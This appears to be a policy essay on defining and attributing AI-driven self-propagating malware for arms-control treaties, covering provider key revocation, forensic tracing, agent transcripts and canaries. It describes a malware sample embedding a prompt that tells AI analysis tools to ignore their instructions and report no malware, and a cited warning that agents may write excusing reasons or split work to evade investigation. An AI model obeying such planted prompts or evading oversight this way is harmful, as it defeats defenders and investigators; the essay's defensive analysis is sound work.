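*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* calls hosted models a new dependency for attackers, and providers have used that dependency against them. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, and a review by Microsoft and OpenAI led to SesameOp's API key being disabled. If every copy of a worm used the same key, closing one account would cut them all off from the model at once.

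A model provider can stop an outbreak, much as seizing a command server can, but nobody at the company chooses which machines the worm infects. The hosted-model worm would therefore fall under the same treaty wordings as Mirai. A ban on spread "without a human decision on each host" would cover it, but a ban on software that keeps spreading without outside servers would not.

The provider also has to notice the attack, which is hard when each prompt looks like a routine programming request, and then find every account the attackers can use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys, so its requests blended in with the owners' own. Another group switched automatically to a victim's keys as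 soon as it stole them.

People were still heavily involved in choosing targets in the operations Anthropic studied, and Anthropic does not describe these two as worms. But a worm that stole keys in the same way could renew its access to a model by infecting more hosts. Providers would have to suspend the keys of one genuine customer after another, and the worm might find new keys faster than providers could suspend them. SecurityWeek reports that SANDWORM_MODE already collects and checks keys for AI providers, but does not report that it uses them to run itself.

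A government would have even less reason to depend on a provider, because it could run an open-weight model on its own server and have the worm call that. The worm would still technically rely on a hosted model, but only the government that launched it could cut off its access. If drafters exempt malware that relies on a hosted model, they should limit the exemption to cases where someone independent of the attacker can cut off that access.

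### When the program can change models

Suppose the provider closes the account when the worm has reached machine 4. A worm with one fixed key stops there. A worm with keys for several providers continues until the last provider closes its account, and some providers may be in countries that do not cooperate with the victim's government. A worm that finds a suitable model on machine 4, or installs one there, can reach machine 10 without any provider.

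None of this matters to a drafter worried about scale, because no person chooses the machines in any of these cases. A drafter who fears an unstoppable outbreak would classify the programs differently. The program with one key is about as easy to stop as malware with a single command server. The program with a local model belongs with the worms that run models on compromised hosts. Zhou and Freeman describe the weights of such a worm as effectively part of the malware's payload, so the model is clearly part of the "self" in "self-propagation". The program with several providers falls in between, since each company can refuse service but none can end the outbreak alone.

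Existing malware already has some ability to change its source of help:

- PROMPTFLUX asked for the latest version of its Gemini model, so it would keep working if Google retired an older one.
- PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new Gemini keys through its command server. If defenders took that server as well, the operators would lose this way of restoring access.
- QUIETVAULT, which Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in real attacks, steals access tokens, which work like passwords, for npm and the code-sharing site GitHub. It used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Drafters who list the permitted kinds of outside help would have to decide whether such a tool counts as the victim's own software or as a hosted model, since it may send its queries to one.

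The model can also change while the malware stays the same. Anthropic found a reseller that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. An attacker could set up a similar relay and replace a blocked model with another, while every copy of the worm kept calling the same address. Closing one model account would then do little unless defenders also shut down the relay.

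Moving the model onto ordinary victims' computers is harder. Hortea and colleagues tested seven small models, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on listing the contents of folders and writing a backdoor. The largest model produced working code within five attempts almost every time, but only when the prompt set out the method as an algorithm and included examples. These were narrow tasks on a machine the attacker had already entered, so the results don't show much about whether such a model could find and break into the next host. Hortea and colleagues conclude that even these models need too much computing power for widespread use in malware today, but they expect this to change as small models improve.

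If a treaty's ban depended on whether a worm actually switched to a local model, the same program could be lawful in an office with only laptops and banned in one with a graphics server. A better test would be whether the program has a working way to continue without the provider. Investigators could check this by running a captured copy in an isolated network that includes a machine able to run a model, with every outside service blocked. If the copy kept spreading, the ban would apply.

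A copy that stopped would be harder to judge. Like Flame, it might receive the missing function later, and the hosted model could supply it, because the program runs whatever code the model returns. None of the programs described here is reported to have gained a new way of spreading like this. But a treaty that counted the possibility would cover nearly all malware that runs code from a model, including programs like HONESTCUE that have never been seen to spread. A narrower rule could count a fallback only if the program already contained it, or if the attacker had arranged for the program to receive it when the provider cut off access.

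## What investigators can establish afterwards

A laboratory test of a captured copy shows what a program can do. To accuse a government of breaking a treaty, investigators would also have to establish what happened in one particular outbreak. Depending on the treaty's wording, they might need to prove that:

- the software made a copy of itself
- one compromised host attacked another
- no person chose each target
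- someone designed the software to spread
- a particular state launched it

Victims have samples of the software and the logs on their own machines. Network companies have traffic records, and model providers have records of the requests their customers' programs sent. But the operator, which may be the accused government, holds the orders.

### Tracing the spread from traffic

In March 2004 a worm called Witty infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes through a flaw in one company's security products. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, reconstructed much of the outbreak without access to the victims' machines. They used two network telescopes, which record traffic sent to mostly unused internet addresses. These addresses receive little legitimate traffic, but a worm that picks addresses at random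 reaches them constantly. Each telescope covered 1/256 of all addresses. One recorded 45.5 million packets (units of data) and detected 12,451 infected addresses.

Witty picked its targets with a simple formula for generating random-looking numbers:

> next number = (214,013 × current number + 2,531,011) mod 2³²

Here "mod 2³²" means the remainder after division by 2³². Witty put the first half of each of three consecutive numbers into a packet's destination. The missing half of the first number had only 65,536 possible values, and only one of them produced the other two halves in the packet. Investigators could therefore work out from a single packet where the sending machine was in the sequence.

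Witty periodically restarted the formula with a reading of the machine's clock. Kumar and colleagues also worked out these readings for machines that had sent enough packets, so they could list every packet those machines had sent, including those the telescopes never saw. When a new victim appeared, they could look for an infected machine that had sent it a packet in the previous ten seconds. The chance that two machines had done so was only about 1 percent. They found a clear peak of such matches but left the full family tree of infections for later work.

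One machine did not follow the formula. It sent packets of a fixed size to a narrow set of addresses, and it appeared near the start of the outbreak but not before. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the attacker had very likely used it to launch Witty, and gave its address to the police. They could find it only because the attacker had mistakenly left a separate launching program running.

This method suits few AI worms. A telescope is useful only if the worm attacks random addresses, and an agent that studies its own network for promising machines may never contact an unused one. A more general method needs only flow records, which show which machine contacted which and when, but not what they sent. Xie, Sekar and colleagues, in *Worm Origin Identification Using Random Moonwalks*, proposed it in 2005. It works backward in time:

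1. Pick a connection at random from the records, for example one from host A to host B.
2. Find the connections that reached host A shortly before that, and pick one of them at random.
3. Repeat until there is no earlier connection to follow or the walk reaches a maximum length.
4. After thousands of walks, rank the connections by how often the walks crossed them.

A worm's later attacks all descend from a few early ones, so the walks tend to converge on those. Xie (2005), in *A Spatiotemporal Event Correlation Approach to Computer Security*, tested this by adding an artificial worm to four hours of real traffic from a university, with about 1.4 million connections among 8,040 hosts. After 10,000 walks, seven or eight of the ten highest-ranked connections had infected a new host. In a test with a worm that attacked only once every 50 seconds, the results also identified the host where it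 had started.

Xie compared this method with one that was given a complete list of the infected hosts and picked connections between them at random. Few of the connections it picked had spread the worm. A list of compromised machines is therefore poor evidence of which machine attacked which.

Network flow records can distinguish between some of the ways an attacker could take over ten machines. If a parent agent starts sub-agents from machine 1, the records show nine attacks from that machine, while self-copying code usually leaves a chain or tree of attacks. However, Duqu also moved from one infected machine to the next, on its operators' orders, so its records could show the same pattern as a worm's.

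AI worms may also be too slow for the method as Xie tested it. The slowest worm in the tests attacked every 100 seconds, whereas investigators would need records going back days to trace one like the Toronto worm. But in the main runs of the Toronto worm, each copy sent its questions to the copy that had created it, so records of that traffic would show which machine was the parent.

Tracing a worm after an attack requires that someone kept traffic records. Xie estimated from 2004 data that the 50 best-connected networks could log traffic on about 90 percent of internet routes. But in *Forensic Analysis for Epidemic Attacks in Federated Networks*, Xie, Sekar and colleagues acknowledge that a central archive is hardly feasible when the networks are competitors with private data. They propose that each network trace the worm through its own records and share with another network only the records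 of traffic between them, which both already have. Rival governments might accept this more readily than a shared archive, and the method still works, though less well, if some networks refuse to take part.

### What the victims' machines show

To prove that software copied itself from one machine to a second, investigators have to look inside both machines for matching software, or at least the same instruction to spread. They also need evidence that the software on the first machine put it on the second. Ordinary logs often do not connect an action with its cause. Jiang, Walters and colleagues (2005) argued in *Provenance-Aware Tracing of Worm Break-in and Contaminations* that this makes it hard to find a worm's point of entry quickly.

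Newer tools store the connections as a graph of programs, files, network links and users. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), investigators can follow the graph backward from a suspicious event to its cause, or forward to its effects. If they trace the event on machine 2 back to a connection from machine 1, and find on machine 1 that the worm opened that connection, the two owners together can prove both the copy and the attack.

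An intruder can break this trail by deleting logs. *HunterAgent* (2026) presents a case in which an attacker broke into a web server, hid a remote-control tool in another program and wiped the security logs. Conventional tools stopped at the gap in the records. An AI agent without constraints filled the gap with a direct link that the operating system could not have produced. The HunterAgent system proposed a longer route, confirmed one step from a surviving record and marked another as a lead to investigate. A treaty body would also have to separate confirmed steps from inferred ones, because an accused government could use one invented step to discredit a whole report.

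### Prompts and keys in place of spreading code

Investigators could easily prove that the Witty worm was designed to copy itself. Its main code was only 675 bytes long, and anyone who could read it would see that it sent out copies of itself 20,000 at a time. Although no procedure can classify every possible program, analysts can usually recognise a routine like this.

An AI agent may have no routine for copying itself. If its harness and model are both general-purpose, the evidence that it was designed to spread is the prompt used to instruct it to do so, along with any tools someone added for packaging and starting copies.

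*LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne, shows how analysts can search for such evidence. Each provider's access keys have a recognisable format, so the researchers could search for them in a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. They found more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 different keys. They also searched for text structured like a prompt and had a small language model judge whether its purpose was malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware that uses a language model.

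A key alone proves little, because most of the 7,000 samples were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Attackers can also make prompts harder to find. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes a version of LameHug that encodes its prompt, so a search for ordinary words would miss it. Analysts who have the file can easily decode that prompt, but they cannot recover one that the malware fetched from a server and never saved.

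Finding an AI malware sample does not prove that anyone used it in an attack. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on machines belonging to customers of Unit 42's parent company between December 2024 and June 2025, the period it checked. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as calling a model while it ran. Investigators would therefore need a sample from a victim's machine, with a record of where and when they found it.

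#### The provider's records

If the prompt is missing from the sample, the model provider may still have it. A provider's log can contain the text and time of each request and reply, along with the customer's account. A reply that names machine 3, followed a minute later by an attack on machine 3, would be strong evidence of how the malware chose its target.

That reply is hard to find among millions of others. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) points out that the victim of an attack can't see which account is behind it, and the provider, which can see the account, can't see the attack. In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic, and the explanation emerged only when the two companies' separate inquiries connected.

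Chocron and colleagues suggest planting distinctive text, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. An authorised body then asks the provider to search its logs for that text within a short period. One example is a reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. An attacker could filter out odd codes, so they also use canaries made of information the agent needs for its task, because removing that information makes the agent work less well.

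A canary has to be in place before the agent reads it, so this method helps most during an attack. After an attack, investigators might be able to search for unusual machine or file names that were already on the victim's network. Organisations could also prepare in advance by hiding identifiers in documents, as *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* proposes, so that providers can recognise stolen documents when someone submits them to a model. The identifiers survive copying and changes of format.

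All of this depends on the provider being honest and keeping its logs. Chocron and colleagues exclude cases where the provider colludes with the attacker, or where the agent's operators run the model on their own machines, as a government could.

### Whether a person chose each target

The absence of a human decision is the hardest element to prove, because investigators cannot search the place where one would have been made. Victims can still gather indirect evidence, but it ranges from convincing to almost worthless depending on the outbreak.

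Speed is the most obvious kind of evidence. The Witty worm infected about 160 machines a minute, so no person could have chosen them individually. An AI worm may be far slower. The Toronto worm started a working copy on a new host about once every eight hours. One person could have approved all of its roughly 20 hosts in less than three and a half hours over the week, even at ten minutes per approval, the upper end of Anthropic's example from the 2025 espionage campaign. In the ten-machine example, an operator could approve nine steps in an hour and a half, so the compromise of all ten machines overnight does not show who chose them.

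The pattern of targets can be better evidence than speed. The Witty worm's random number formula let investigators recalculate the addresses an infected machine would attack. If the packets went to those addresses, that is direct proof that software chose the targets.

Even so, experts disagree about the first few seconds. Kumar and colleagues found that 110 machines at a US military site appeared within ten seconds of the launch, much too soon for random attacks to have reached them. They concluded that the attacker had started with a list of known targets. They considered whether these machines had instead caught the worm while monitoring traffic to other addresses, but rejected this because many had started attacking before any infected packet reached their part of the network.

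Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes that a person picked the Witty worm's first hundred or so victims. The worm attached scraps of memory to its packets, and some of these scraps passed from one victim to the next. *The (wrong) theory* uses them to trace four generations of infection in the first third of a second, with 80 percent of infected systems descending from one host. Analysts had the worm's code and much of its traffic, but they still disagreed about how it started ten years after the outbreak.

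Investigators cannot recalculate a language model's output from a formula. Rerunning the agent helps less than it would with ordinary software, because the same instructions can lead to different actions. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) report that when they asked the agent platform OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of notes. Its behaviour still varied when they fixed every condition they could control.

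Rerunning a captured agent many times could show that it is able to spread without help, and how often it does so, but not whether it had help in the real outbreak. Suppose the agent attacked machine 3 in the outbreak but attacks machine 5 in a rerun. The difference would not show that a person had intervened. A rerun that matched the outbreak would not rule out intervention either, since a person might also have chosen machine 3.

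#### Isolation and the agent's own records

If complete records from the edge of the network show that the compromised machines had no outside contact between the first break-in and the last, investigators can conclude that no outside operator chose the later targets during the attack. They would still have to check whether the agent carried a list of targets that someone had prepared before the launch.

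This argument works for an agent that carries its own weights, but not for malware that calls a hosted model, because that malware has to send traffic outside the network. However, investigators who have only flow records could mistake a person's commands for a model's answers. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found malware that sent its commands through a web address resembling one for a language model, although the requests lacked the usual headers.

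Agents also keep their own records, which a self-copying agent may leave on the victim's machine. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's session transcripts contain messages, tool use and some of the model's reasoning. Investigators can often use these transcripts to trace an action to a user's message, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions into four classes: those a user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started by itself, and those investigators cannot classify. The last class matters as much as the others for a treaty, because a missing message does not prove that nobody sent one.

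When one OpenClaw agent starts another, the sub-agent's transcript can label the parent's instructions as coming from the "user", so an investigator could mistake them for a person's. Depending on the settings, the platform may delete its entry for a sub-agent as soon as the work ends or, by default, 60 minutes after creating it, though the sub-agent's transcript often survives. The model's stated reasoning is weak evidence because many providers now show only a summary, and it often omits what influenced the model.

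OpenClaw has a function that holds risky actions until a person approves them. If a worm had a similar function and kept its records on each host, victims could see whether it had waited for approval. But a worm's builder has no reason to leave such records and could easily falsify them.

#### Approval records

The best evidence is the operator's own record of approvals. METR could work out which agents had directed others in the July 2026 attack because OpenAI cooperated and gave it the agents' transcripts. An intelligence service accused of breaking a treaty is unlikely to cooperate. It could refuse by citing secrecy, or produce approvals that an officer wrote after the event.

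Records that an outsider seals at the time would be harder to fabricate later. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a system in which a separate component, rather than the agent, labels the source of each instruction and preserves the record. A government could in principle use something similar and disclose the approvals only if another state accused it. However, it would have to install the system before the operation and route every agent through it, and a service that wanted to cheat could run another agent without it.

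Drafters could instead require that, once the victims have established the other elements, the accused government prove it approved each target. This would ease the victims' task, but a government might accept a finding against it rather than open its files. Governments would also need protection from false accusations, because one that had nothing to do with an outbreak would have no approvals to show. Investigators would therefore have to prove who launched the worm before they could ask for the approval records.

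### Who launched it

Tracing a worm to its first machine does not identify the person or government that used it. In Witty's case, the trail led to an address at a European internet provider for home users. Kumar and colleagues speculated that the attacker was an insider at the company whose products Witty exploited, but they could not prove it from the traffic. They also noted that attackers can hide by working through a chain of machines they have compromised.

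A model account key found in a sample may also lead investigators to another victim rather than the attacker, since attackers steal keys. Investigators can follow the trail further by combining company records, payments and legal orders, but this takes time and needs the cooperation of every country the trail passes through.

AI may also remove clues that analysts have relied on. Shared code helped connect Duqu with Stuxnet, but an agent built from an open-weight model and a public harness contains little that is unique to one group. Its prompt may be the only distinctive part, and anyone can write a prompt in Russian or Chinese and leave it behind to mislead investigators.

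Attackers already plant misleading details to disguise malware. Unit 42 describes an installer digitally signed in Dropbox's name and another file disguised as part of a Chinese security product. Both were probably meant to fool the victim, but a government could use the same methods to implicate a rival. Check Point Research found a malware sample containing a prompt for AI analysis tools to ignore their instructions and report no malware. *HANSARD* warns that an agent that expects an investigation may write reasons that excuse its actions, or divide the work so that no single agent appears essential.

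Evidence is much harder to plant when it comes from several independent owners. Someone who wanted to fake a worm's spread from one machine to another would have to make consistent changes to the logs on both machines and to the network company's records. Investigators can therefore be more confident about the path a worm took than about who wrote it, since identifying the author may depend on a few details in one file.

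The best proof of authorship may come from spying. A government that had broken into the operator's command server might have the launch order. If it published the order, the operator would learn about the break-in and cut off its access, so the accuser may prefer to announce its conclusion without the evidence. Other states would have to decide whether to trust the accuser. The accuser could show the material privately to a small panel, but the accused government would want to see it too, if only to argue that it was fake.

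Evidence from companies raises a similar problem of trust. Anthropic, an American company, holds the records of how its model was used in the 2025 campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept those records without an independent check, and such a check would require Anthropic to reveal customer data and some of its detection methods.

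### Who holds the evidence

| Element | Evidence that could prove it | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software made a copy | Matching software or instructions on two hosts, and a log of the transfer | The hosts' owners | Copies may change, and intruders may delete logs |
| A compromised host attacked another | Flow records and host logs, or telescope data if the worm attacks random addresses | Network companies, the hosts' owners and telescope operators | Movement that an operator directs can leave the same trail |
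| No person chose each target | Very fast spread, targets that follow a formula, no outside contact, agent transcripts, model replies and approval records | Victims, network companies and model providers, but only the operator has the approvals | Slow spread leaves time for approvals, and the operator can hide or forge records |
| Someone designed the software to spread | Spreading code, a prompt, added tools and requests to a model | Victims, security companies and model providers | The prompt may be missing or planted |
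| A particular state launched it | The first machine, accounts, payments, intercepted messages and launch orders | Network companies, model providers, intelligence services and the accused state | Attackers use other people's machines and keys, and governments protect their sources |

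## Candidate treaty definitions tested against the cases

Victims can often prove the path a worm took, but they can rarely prove that nobody approved each step. Drafters therefore have a reason to prefer definitions based on paths, if those definitions also sort the cases correctly. The six candidates below are illustrations, each written as a single treaty sentence. The third adapts a definition that Halstead and Righetti published in 2026.

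1. Copying: "Self-propagating software is software that transmits a copy of itself to another host."
2. Capability: "Self-propagating software is software that someone designed to spread from host to host, or that is able to do so."
3. Decision: "Self-propagation is the spread of software from host to host without a separate decision by a human operator on each host."
4. Chain: "Self-propagation occurs when one compromised host compromises another, and that host compromises a third."
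5. List: "Self-propagation is the spread of software to any host that its operator did not list individually before launch."
6. Presumption: "If software spreads through two or more generations without the hosts' owners' consent, a tribunal shall presume that the state that launched it used self-propagating software, unless that state produces records, made before each step, of a human decision on that step."

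### The GovAI definition

Halstead and Righetti, of the research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define a worm as malware that "can autonomously propagate" between computer systems "without requiring the attacker to separately compromise each system". The decision sentence turns the second half of this definition into a test of what the operator did.

Halstead and Righetti use different words when they set out which worms their risk estimates cover. They define a data-damaging worm as malware "designed to propagate automatically" and exclude worms that can change their own code after release. The difference hardly affects their estimates, which they base on WannaCry and NotPetya, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty. "Designed to" would exclude a coding agent that nobody meant to spread, which "can" would cover. Excluding worms that can change their code would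 exempt the Toronto worm, which sometimes altered its own.

The paper's definition includes worms that need a victim's help, such as opening an attachment. Of the 17 major worms it lists from 1999 to 2017, 11 spread at least partly by email. "Autonomously" therefore has to mean "without further work by the attacker" rather than "without any human action". If the decision sentence mentioned only "a human decision", a government could argue that every victim who opened an attachment had made one.

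### Six definitions, six cases

The four versions of the ten-machine break-in should be compared with two lawful cases. The first is an authorised security test. Akamai's *Guardicore Infection Monkey documentation hub* describes a free tool in which a server controls a "worm-like" agent that scans a network and spreads through it. In the test, the company that owns the ten machines runs this tool on them and lets it find its own targets for several generations. In the second case, the company sends an update to 5,000 laptops, and the update program copies itself to nearby laptops so that they don't all have to download it from one server.

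A good definition would cover the self-copying code and the malware that calls a hosted model, and exclude the other four cases. Cases that a definition misclassifies by this standard are in bold. A drafter who worries about scale would also cover the remote sub-agents, and one who fears an unstoppable outbreak might exclude the hosted-model malware.

| Definition | Self-copying code | Remote sub-agents | Directed lateral movement | Malware calling a hosted model | Authorised test | Software update |
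|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Covered | Not covered | **Covered if the tool copies itself** | **Not covered if "itself" includes the model** | **Covered** | **Covered** |
| Capability | Covered | **Covered if the parent could copy itself** | **Covered if the tool can copy itself on command** | Covered | **Covered** | **Covered** |
| Decision | Covered | **Covered** | Not covered | Covered | **Covered** | **Covered** |
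| Chain | Covered | Not covered | **Covered if the operator attacks machine 3 from machine 2** | Covered | **Covered unless "compromised" implies a lack of consent** | Not covered |
| List | Covered | **Covered** | **Covered** | Covered | **Covered** | Not covered if the company listed every laptop |
| Presumption | Covered | Not covered | **Covered if there is a chain and the state produces no records** | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

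Adding "without the owner's consent" to the first five sentences would correct nearly all the errors in the last two columns. The consent would have to cover what the software does. Otherwise a government could order a domestic software company to send out a worm as an update, and cite as consent the licence in which customers had agreed to receive updates.

A consent clause does not exclude directed lateral movement, because the intruder has no consent there either. Five of the six definitions can cover such movement by mistake, which matters because intelligence services ordinarily work this way.

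### Copying: loaders and downloaded weights

A government could evade the sentence about copying by using a separate loader, as Mirai did, or by having a small harness download the model's weights from a public site.

Drafters could close both gaps with "software that causes itself, or other software with an instruction to keep spreading, to run on another host". This definition would apply regardless of which machine supplied the files. Without the consent clause, it would also cover ordinary office software.

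A treaty that tests for the instruction to keep spreading also doesn't need to test how similar two programs are. A percentage threshold would work poorly. If the treaty counted two programs as copies when they shared 70 percent of their files, successive copies of a worm that rewrote its harness at every step might fall below the threshold, while two unrelated agents built on the same public harness and open weights would far exceed it.

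But an instruction is harder to find than a file, so the redraft makes the definition more accurate and harder to check.

### Capability: descendants that learn to spread

In the capability sentence, "able to do so" is too broad because it covers ordinary coding agents. "Designed to spread" may be too narrow, because a government can build a worm from a general-purpose model and a public harness and truthfully say that nobody designed either one to spread.

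A better definition would drop "able" and use "designed, configured or instructed to spread". It would then cover the general agent that a prompt turned into a worm, but not a company's coding agent without such a prompt.

The remaining case is altered descendants. A government could release an agent with no instruction to spread and no tools for it, and rely on the agent, or the model it calls, to write them later. Every copy that investigators recovered from the early days of the operation would comply with the treaty. If drafters added "or that could acquire this function after launch", the definition would cover nearly all software that accepts updates. A narrower addition would make the state that launched the agent responsible for whatever its descendants did, but that would be a rule about conduct, so investigators would again have to prove what happened in a particular outbreak.

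A ban on possessing such software would also end research like that of Guan and colleagues, so drafters would do better to ban only its release onto other people's hosts.

### Decision: one approval for thousands of addresses

The decision sentence best fits Fei's worry about scale. Its main gap is batch approval. If an officer signs one order with 5,000 addresses attached, the government can say that the officer decided on each address because each is in the order, while a rival can say that the officer made one decision and a scanning program made the rest.

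If drafters required the order to name every host, a program could produce the names. If they limited each order to 50 hosts, the officer could sign 100 orders in a row. If they required a written reason for each host, such as "mail server of the procurement office", a language model could write 5,000 plausible reasons in an afternoon.

Limiting the rate of approval looks more promising. In Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, a person took at least two minutes to review the findings and approve a break-in. At two minutes each, one officer could approve 240 hosts in an eight-hour shift. Approving the Witty worm's targets as fast as it infected them would have required 320 officers working at once. A treaty could provide that approvals above some hourly rate do not count as decisions. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would at least rule out orders that nobody could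 have read.

A rate limit would not restrict a worm as slow as the Toronto worm. But if an officer really did approve each host, the spread was under human direction and the definition should not cover it.

The limit would also affect some lawful work. For example, police with a court order might want to install a removal program on thousands of infected routers without the owners' consent or a separate decision on each router. The treaty could exempt court-ordered work on hosts inside the state's own territory, although a removal program that spread by itself might not stay there.

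### Chain: relays and wide, shallow attacks

Victims can check whether an attack fits the chain sentence without knowing the operator's orders, but a government could hide the chain with relays. If the copy on machine 2 attacked machine 3 through a rented server, the owner of machine 3 would see only an attack from an unknown server, with nothing to connect it to machine 2. Adding "directly or through other machines" would make the definition cover relayed attacks, but investigators would still need the relay's records to trace them.

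The addition also leaves open how much machine 2 must contribute. If it were enough for machine 2 to supply a stolen password that a person later typed in from elsewhere, a large share of ordinary intrusions would count as chains. Drafters could exclude that case and still cover the relay by requiring that software on machine 2 start the attack on machine 3. This wording would also cover police who sent a removal program from one infected machine to the next, unless the treaty exempted them.

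A government could also keep the attack shallow by having a parent agent attack 1,000 hosts directly from machine 1, so that the attack never gets past generation one. Depth is a fair sign that software is spreading by itself but a poor measure of how many hosts an attack has reached, so a drafter worried about scale would also want the limit on hosts suggested for remote sub-agents.

Software can limit its propagation depth. According to Akamai's *Frequently asked questions*, users can raise Infection Monkey's "propagation depth" setting to simulate a deeper attack. A cautious government could set a similar limit of one in its own agents. But because testers can also change the depth, a chain rule without a consent clause would cover a routine test if the tester set it to two.

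The word "host" may also be too narrow. Fei mentions WeWorm, which the security company Calif built with AI in about a week and which could hijack accounts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat through unanswered calls. It is doubtful whether a worm that takes over an account but not the phone has compromised a host. Drafters could write "host or account", which would add little burden for lawful users as long as the sentence still required a compromise.

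### List: a target list drawn too widely

The list sentence would put almost every intrusion in breach, including one in which a person chose every step, because the list must be fixed before launch and operators often learn what is in a network only after breaking into it. Security testers also choose whether to list targets in advance. Akamai's *Network breach* explains that they can name specific targets, which is faster, or have Infection Monkey scan the local network, which is more realistic.

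Drafters could let the operator add hosts during the operation by signed order. This corrects the error for directed lateral movement, but it turns the list into a set of decisions, which raises the same problem of batch approval.

The list would also need a maximum length for the whole operation, because otherwise a file of all 4.3 billion or so IPv4 addresses would satisfy the sentence. Because of the consent clause, this maximum would not hinder a company that updates 5,000 laptops.

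Addresses are also a bad way to identify machines. Internet providers reassign them, and many offices use the same ranges for their internal networks, so an entry such as 10.0.0.2 could match a machine at each of thousands of companies. A list would have to identify each machine by something more permanent, such as a serial number or a security key, which an attacker may not know before breaking in.

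### Presumption: making the accused state produce its records

The presumption sentence borrows its factual test from the chain definition and leaves the question of human decisions to the party that has the answer. A case would go through four steps:

1. The victims show that the software spread from one host to a second and from there to a third.
2. The owners confirm that they had not consented.
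3. The accuser proves which state launched the software.
4. The accused state either produces records of a decision on each host, or the tribunal finds a breach.

International courts have been reluctant to shift the burden of proof like this. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself shift the burden. But because that control kept Britain from getting direct evidence, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. States could go further by agreeing to the presumption in a treaty.

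An unfair finding would most obviously harm a government with a tool like Duqu. Its operators would have complied with the treaty by choosing each host, but their attacks would still form a chain from host to host. To clear itself, the government would have to show a tribunal whom it had spied on and when, although closed hearings would reduce the harm from disclosure.

The opposite danger is that a guilty government forges approvals after it is accused. To prevent this, the treaty could require governments to lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of each approval with a neutral body before taking the approved step. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly recover the document from it if the document includes a long random number. If accused, a government would disclose its approvals, and the neutral body would check that they match the fingerprints.

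Fingerprints prove when a government made a record, but not that a person thought about it. A government could lodge approvals for 100,000 hosts in advance and then release a worm among them. The presumption therefore needs the same limit on the rate of approvals as the decision sentence. With that limit, a government would find it almost impossible to excuse a fast outbreak, and its excuse for a slow one would depend on whether the records looked genuine.

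A government could also avoid the rule by never going beyond generation one, which would be a fairly good outcome. The presumption would apply even when no official had meant a worm to spread. Melanie Sisson of Brookings warns, according to AsiaOne, that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The government would then have no approvals to show for the later steps, so the tribunal would find a breach. Drafters might let a prompt warning to the victims reduce the penalty.

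### How well each definition could be checked

These ratings assume that investigators arrive after the outbreak, that the victims cooperate and that the accused government does not. Under all six definitions, accusing a state also requires proof of who launched the software.

| Definition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Fair | Two owners can compare files and transfer logs, but the redraft depends on finding an instruction |
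| Capability | Fair | A captured copy that spreads in a test settles the matter, while one that stays idle settles nothing |
| Decision | Poor | The operator holds the approvals, and only a very fast outbreak rules them out |
| Chain | Good | Host logs and traffic records can show the path, unless relays or deleted logs hide part of it |
| List | Poor, or good if the software must carry its list | Investigators can compare a recovered list with the infected hosts, but not one kept in the operator's files |
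| Presumption | Good | The victims prove the chain, and missing records count against the accused |

The chain and the presumption have the same rating because victims would have to prove the same path, but they treat directed lateral movement differently. A government that works by hand breaks a rule based on the chain alone and has no defence, whereas the presumption lets it defend itself by giving up some secrecy. Of the six definitions, the presumption with a consent clause makes the fewest errors in the table, and the accused government can correct the one that remains.

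That does not make governments likely to accept it. The Wassenaar members struggled to agree on wording that affected only exporters. Here each government would have to accept that a tribunal could find against it for keeping silent.

### Rules on targets and effects

There is a case for giving up on the definition and regulating what an attack hits. AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang, Sisson's fellow contributor to the Brookings publication, wants red lines against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, and protections for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. A pure version of this approach might read: "No party shall disrupt hospitals, banks or power systems in another party's territory." (This sentence too is an illustration.)

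Such a rule would treat all four versions of the ten-machine break-in alike. If the machines belonged to a hospital and the intruder encrypted its records, the state responsible would be in breach whether it used a worm, sub-agents or a person at a keyboard. Nobody would have to decide what a copy was, and the hospital would know that its systems had stopped. The rule would not become obsolete when the technology changed. It would also cover a large group of coordinated agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which a definition of self-propagation leaves out.

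An effects rule covers even worms that carry no harmful payload. According to Halstead and Righetti, SQL Slammer infected more than 75,000 systems in 2003 and did its damage only through the traffic it created. Under such a rule, a victim whose network failed could complain without proving that anyone designed the worm to cause damage.

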